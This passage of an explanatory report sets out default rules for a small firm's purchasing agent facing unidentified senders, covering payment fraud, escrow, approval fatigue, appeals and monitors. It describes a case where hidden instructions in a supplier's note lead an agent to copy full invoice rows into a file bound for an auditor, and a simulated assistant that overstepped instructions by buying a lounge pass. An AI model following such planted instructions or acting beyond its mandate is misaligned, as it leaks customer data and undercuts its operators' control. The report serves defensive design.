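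3. *Who bears the loss?* A firm may gamble with its own money but not with a customer's privacy, so a loss that falls on outsiders needs a stricter default.
4. *Does the act use the principal's authority?* Anyone can read out a public price list, but only the firm can pay from its account or open its records. An impostor wants to borrow that power.

The agent permits an act that costs almost nothing and doesn't use the firm's authority. It permits an act that uses that authority only if the firm can cheaply undo it, or if the loss would be small and fall on the firm itself. It refuses anything else until a further step, such as a phone call, has reduced the risk.

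Published guidance supports parts of this rule. The first two questions follow advice on classifying acts from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, suggests human approval for high-stakes and irreversible acts, and for purchases above an amount the user chooses. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk acts. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends confirming changes to account information through a second channel.

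The questions about who bears the loss and whose authority the act uses are inferences from the break-even formula and the cases of fraud and mistaken identity. The order of the rows below and all the dollar limits are inferences too. The rule as a whole is untested.

| Act for an unidentified party | Can the firm undo it? | Who could lose what | Uses the firm's authority? | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
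| Answer a question about public prices | It has no need to | The firm: a little computing time | No | Permit, with a limit on messages | Inferred |
| Reserve a table in stock for a day | Yes | The firm: perhaps one sale | Yes | Permit, one per party | Inferred |
| Send a $150 stool before payment | Rarely | The firm: $150 | Yes | Permit, up to a cap | Inferred |
| Pause a payment that is not yet due | Yes | The supplier: a day's delay | Yes | Permit once, for 24 hours | Inferred |
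| Buy $5,000 of timber from a new seller | Partly | The firm: $5,000 | Yes | Refuse to pay before delivery | IMDA for human approval, the rest inferred |
| Block or report somebody else | Partly | That party: its business | Yes | Refuse, and let a person decide | Inferred |
| Disclose a customer's file | No | The customer: privacy and perhaps money | Yes | Refuse unless the customer agrees and the recipient proves its identity | IMDA for human approval, the rest inferred |
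| Change a supplier's payment details | Only if a bank freezes the money in time | The firm and the supplier: $20,000 or more | Yes | Refuse until a known contact confirms it and a person approves | FBI for the second channel, IMDA for human approval |

Reversibility alone would be a poor guide. IMDA's examples of irreversible acts include sending communications, so a firm that took them literally would need a person to approve every answer about the price of a table.

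### Eight messages

Suppose the furniture maker also lets its purchasing agent answer the general inbox, and eight messages arrive from senders it can't identify.

| Message | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Somebody asks what an oak table costs | It answers from the public price list |
| A new customer orders a $150 stool and wants to pay on delivery | It accepts and adds $150 to its running total for unidentified customers |
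| The timber supplier's supposed accounts agent wants the $20,000 sent to a new account | It keeps the old details and asks the manager to ring the number on file |
| An unknown agent says that tomorrow's payment to a varnish supplier will go to a thief, and asks it to stop the transfer | It pauses the payment for 24 hours and asks the manager to ring the varnish supplier |
| An unknown timber company offers $5,000 of oak at a discount if the firm pays today | It declines to pay today and offers a small trial order or payment through escrow |
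| A supposed courier asks for a customer's home address | It refuses and offers to pass a message to the customer |
| A stranger's agent says that a glue supplier is a cheat and asks the firm to block it | It leaves the supplier alone and records the claim for the manager |
| A stranger says a driver has collapsed in the firm's yard and asks for the gate code | It phones the staff at once, tells the stranger to call an ambulance and keeps the code |

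If nobody can reach the timber supplier before the invoice is due, the agent should pay the old account. If that account is closed, the payment will normally bounce, which delays it by a few days, but money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. If the delay would stop the next delivery and leave the workshop idle, the manager should try harder to reach the supplier another way.

The message about the driver contains two requests, one to raise the alarm and one for the gate code. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but a burglar could use the code. The agent can therefore raise the alarm without believing the stranger, and the staff can open the gate themselves. If the workshop is empty, the agent can ring the ambulance service and give the code to the dispatcher, whose identity it knows because it chose the number itself. Staff who need to override a rule in an emergency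 can do so under their own names, as hospital staff do.

### Proof, phone calls and caps

Asking for proof takes one message, and an honest party with a credential can answer in seconds. But the proof has to come from someone the firm has reason to trust. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public registries where people can list and review AI agents. More than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by May 2026, but only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid entry with a working service address.

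The reviews were even less useful. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. The median cost of inventing or destroying a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents. The purchasing agent could learn almost nothing about an unknown timber company from a good score there.

When a sender claims to be someone the firm knows, calling back on a known number works better. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* gives customers the same advice, though the FBI's notice has no figure for how many frauds a second channel prevents. A call helps less with the new timber company because the firm has no number on file for it.

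A cap suits customers who have no way to prove themselves. If 5% of new customers never pay and refusing an honest one costs the firm $20, the firm can risk up to $380 on each unchecked order under the break-even formula. A cap doesn't make fraud less likely, and if the firm publishes it, fraudsters can order just below it. The share of bad customers at that level may then rise, so the firm should lower the cap if losses start to cluster there.

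### Escrow and delay

In *escrow*, a third party holds a buyer's money until an agreed condition is met, usually delivery. Some payment systems for AI agents lack this step. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, describe one called x402, in which an agent signs a payment and gets what it paid for in the same exchange. That works for buying a single web page, but not for timber that arrives next week. Their alternative has five steps:

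1. The seller quotes a price.
2. The buyer's money goes into a hold with a time limit.
3. The seller delivers.
4. The seller collects the money.
5. If the deal falls through, the buyer gets a refund.

This would suit the $5,000 timber order but would not help with the bank change, because the timber has already arrived and the only question is which account belongs to the supplier.

Escrow also fails when an agent needs the money to do the job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs where the customer risks only a fee, such as preparing slides, from jobs where the customer must hand over capital first, such as trading. For trading, it proposes an underwriter that, like an insurer, charges a premium and promises to repay certain losses. The underwriter can also require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

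An evaluator, either a person or a program, must decide whether the seller delivered, and a dishonest seller will try to influence that decision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. The furniture maker could itself inspect the timber, but then the seller would have to trust the furniture maker.

Delay is usually cheaper than escrow, and it works much better before a payment than after one. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the bureau's recovery team handled 3,574 cases in 2025 with losses of $833 million, and got banks to freeze $507 million, or 61%. At that rate, about $7,800 of a misdirected $20,000 would not be frozen. A typical victim may do worse, because the team takes only cases that meet its criteria and frozen money may not be returned.

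Every delay needs an end date and a decision about what happens on that date. Otherwise, a delay for checking can become a permanent refusal that nobody had to justify.

### How often should the agent ask a person?

People who approve many requests soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who did was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

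An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. That gap is very large, though Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than a business owner would be because they were not risking their own files.

Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A manager who reads the same email as the purchasing agent may also add little, but if she phones the supplier, she gets evidence that the agent didn't have.

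Poor prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better approval prompts on 80 volunteers. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and to 24% when the prompt combined those facts into a statement of the likely result. With only 20 people per version, the drop from 32.5% to 24% could be chance. The best prompt also increased decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approval of legitimate requests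 from 92% to 86%.

The manager's prompt for the bank change should therefore read something like "This will send $20,000, and all later payments, to an account that nobody has confirmed", because "Update supplier record?" would hide the risk.

Asking users for approval less often is not enough by itself to prevent unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its instructions, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the unwanted ones, although the two groups did not see exactly the same requests.

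The furniture maker should therefore settle most cases in its table and reserve "ask" for acts where a person can find out something new. It should also check that the person is still paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean they are approving automatically. The firm could test this more directly by occasionally sending the manager a fake bank-change request that cannot move any money.

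### When may the agent act against a stranger?

The agent should refuse by default to report, publicly accuse or retaliate against anybody, and a missing credential should never be enough to change that. An exception requires evidence of something the party did, and a person should make the decision. For example, the manager might report a fraudulent email to the bank after the real supplier confirms that it didn't send the message. The report should describe the message and the account number without accusing the supplier whose name the fraudster used.

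The agent can protect itself in small ways without asking its manager. If a sender floods it with messages, it can answer more slowly or ignore that sender for an hour. These measures are easy to undo and do little harm to an honest sender. Blocking a whole company's domain could cut off people who did nothing wrong, so the manager should make that decision.

One stranger's accusation is poor evidence against another stranger, and 20 accusations may be no better, since one competitor could have sent them all. The agent should look for evidence of its own, such as a missing delivery, and give the glue supplier a chance to answer.

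### When the identity check is down

If the agent's regular self-test shows that its identity check is broken, the agent should stop treating failed checks as evidence against anyone. USS Gettysburg's crew missed this kind of fault.

Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor with three possible results: allowed, violation and unknown. In their tests, the system blocked an action if the result was violation or unknown. The distinction between those two still matters after the block, because a violation such as a failed signature may justify an investigation, while an unknown result caused by an unavailable service justifies only waiting.

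IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor can be reached. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents keep some functions running when others fail. An agent can follow both recommendations by holding only the actions that need the unavailable check. When the check is available again, the agent should recheck the requests it held, so that honest parties don't have to notice the failure and resubmit them.

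### How can a refused party appeal?

When an agent refuses a request, it should state which proof is missing and how to appeal to a person. The appeal must not depend on whatever caused the refusal. For example, a supplier whose signing key has stopped working should be able to appeal without a signature. The firm should set a deadline for answering appeals and should not treat an appeal as a sign of guilt.

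There is little guidance on this. The Digital Transformation Agency asks for documented ways to pass problems to people. Hua and colleagues include time limits for claims and disputes, but their system covers parties that have already signed an agreement, and a refused stranger has not signed one.

Appeals may cost a firm more than they earn. Suppose 1,000 strangers, 50 of them bad, each ask for $2,000 of goods on credit, and the agent uses a check that passes 95% of honest parties and 10% of bad ones. It will refuse about 48 honest parties and 45 bad ones. Suppose all of them appeal, each review costs $10, and the reviewer clears 90% of the honest parties and 2% of the bad ones. The firm then spends about $925 on reviews and loses about $1,800 to fraud, but earns only about $855 from the honest customers it recovers, at $20 each.

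If each wrongful refusal also costs the honest party $200, the total benefit rises to about $9,400, far more than the cost. A firm that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore offer too few appeals. Even such a firm still benefits from offering some, because it learns from successful appeals which honest parties its agent is turning away.

### Can anyone audit a rule with so many rows?

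An auditor can check a single default quickly, while a table with several conditions gives a firm more room for mistakes and excuses. But ordinary software can enforce the table and record which row it used, the four answers and who approved the act. IMDA prefers such fixed controls to instructions in a model's prompt, especially for riskier acts. A single default also needs exceptions in practice, and an auditor would have to check those too.

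But somebody has to match each act to a row. Yan had a language model label software tools by what they could do, such as spending or deleting. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs. In a simulation where users had forbidden one kind of act, the labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped.

The furniture maker could label its few tools by hand and apply the strictest row to anything unlabelled. The software must still check what a tool is sending, because the same email tool can send a price list or a customer's file. If several agents share the work, their records may be scattered, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns can make it hard to tell which agent caused an error. A firm that can't maintain such a table would be safer with default-deny and a short list of exceptions.

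### What if small permissions add up to a large harm?

A stranger could ask on Monday who approves invoices, on Tuesday what the invoices look like and on Wednesday when the firm pays them. Each answer might seem harmless, but together they would help him forge a convincing invoice. He could also order 100 stools under 100 names, keeping each order below the cap.

Hossain and colleagues give an example in which even the recipient is legitimate. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so a check of that request alone finds nothing wrong.

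The best defence is to keep running totals and track where information came from. The purchasing agent could have one weekly limit for each unidentified party and another for all of them together, since a party can easily take a new name. It could also mark any file made from customer records as containing customer data, whatever the file is called. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks files in this way, detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked the violations it detected, the share of tests in which one agent acted unsafely fell from 43% to 5%.

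Some harm would still get through. The monitor missed about one violation in ten, and it can't detect what a stranger has learned elsewhere. Shared limits also create a new way to attack the firm. If the weekly limit for all unidentified customers is $1,500, a competitor can use it up with ten fake orders for $150 stools, and every honest newcomer that week will have to pay in advance.

### Could a stranger halt the agent by asking it to stop?

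Under the rule, a stranger can pause one named payment, once, for 24 hours, and only if the delay would do almost no harm. The manager can stop anything for as long as she likes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would let the agent tell her order from a forgery.

The agent also needs a limit on the total number of pauses. Anthropic's programming agent goes back to asking the user when its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent can't make progress. The purchasing agent could similarly hand the decision to the manager after three requests in a day to pause payments.

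When a pause ends, the agent's next step should depend on the payment. The agent can release a payment to an account the firm has used for years. If the account details changed last week, it should keep holding the payment until somebody confirms them.

These limits will sometimes block a real warning. If a thief has stolen a supplier's mailbox and keys, the supplier can't sign a request to stop the payment, and may have to write from an unfamiliar address on the day it is due. An attacker could also send three false warnings every morning until the manager stops reading them, then steal the money on a day when the fourth warning is true.
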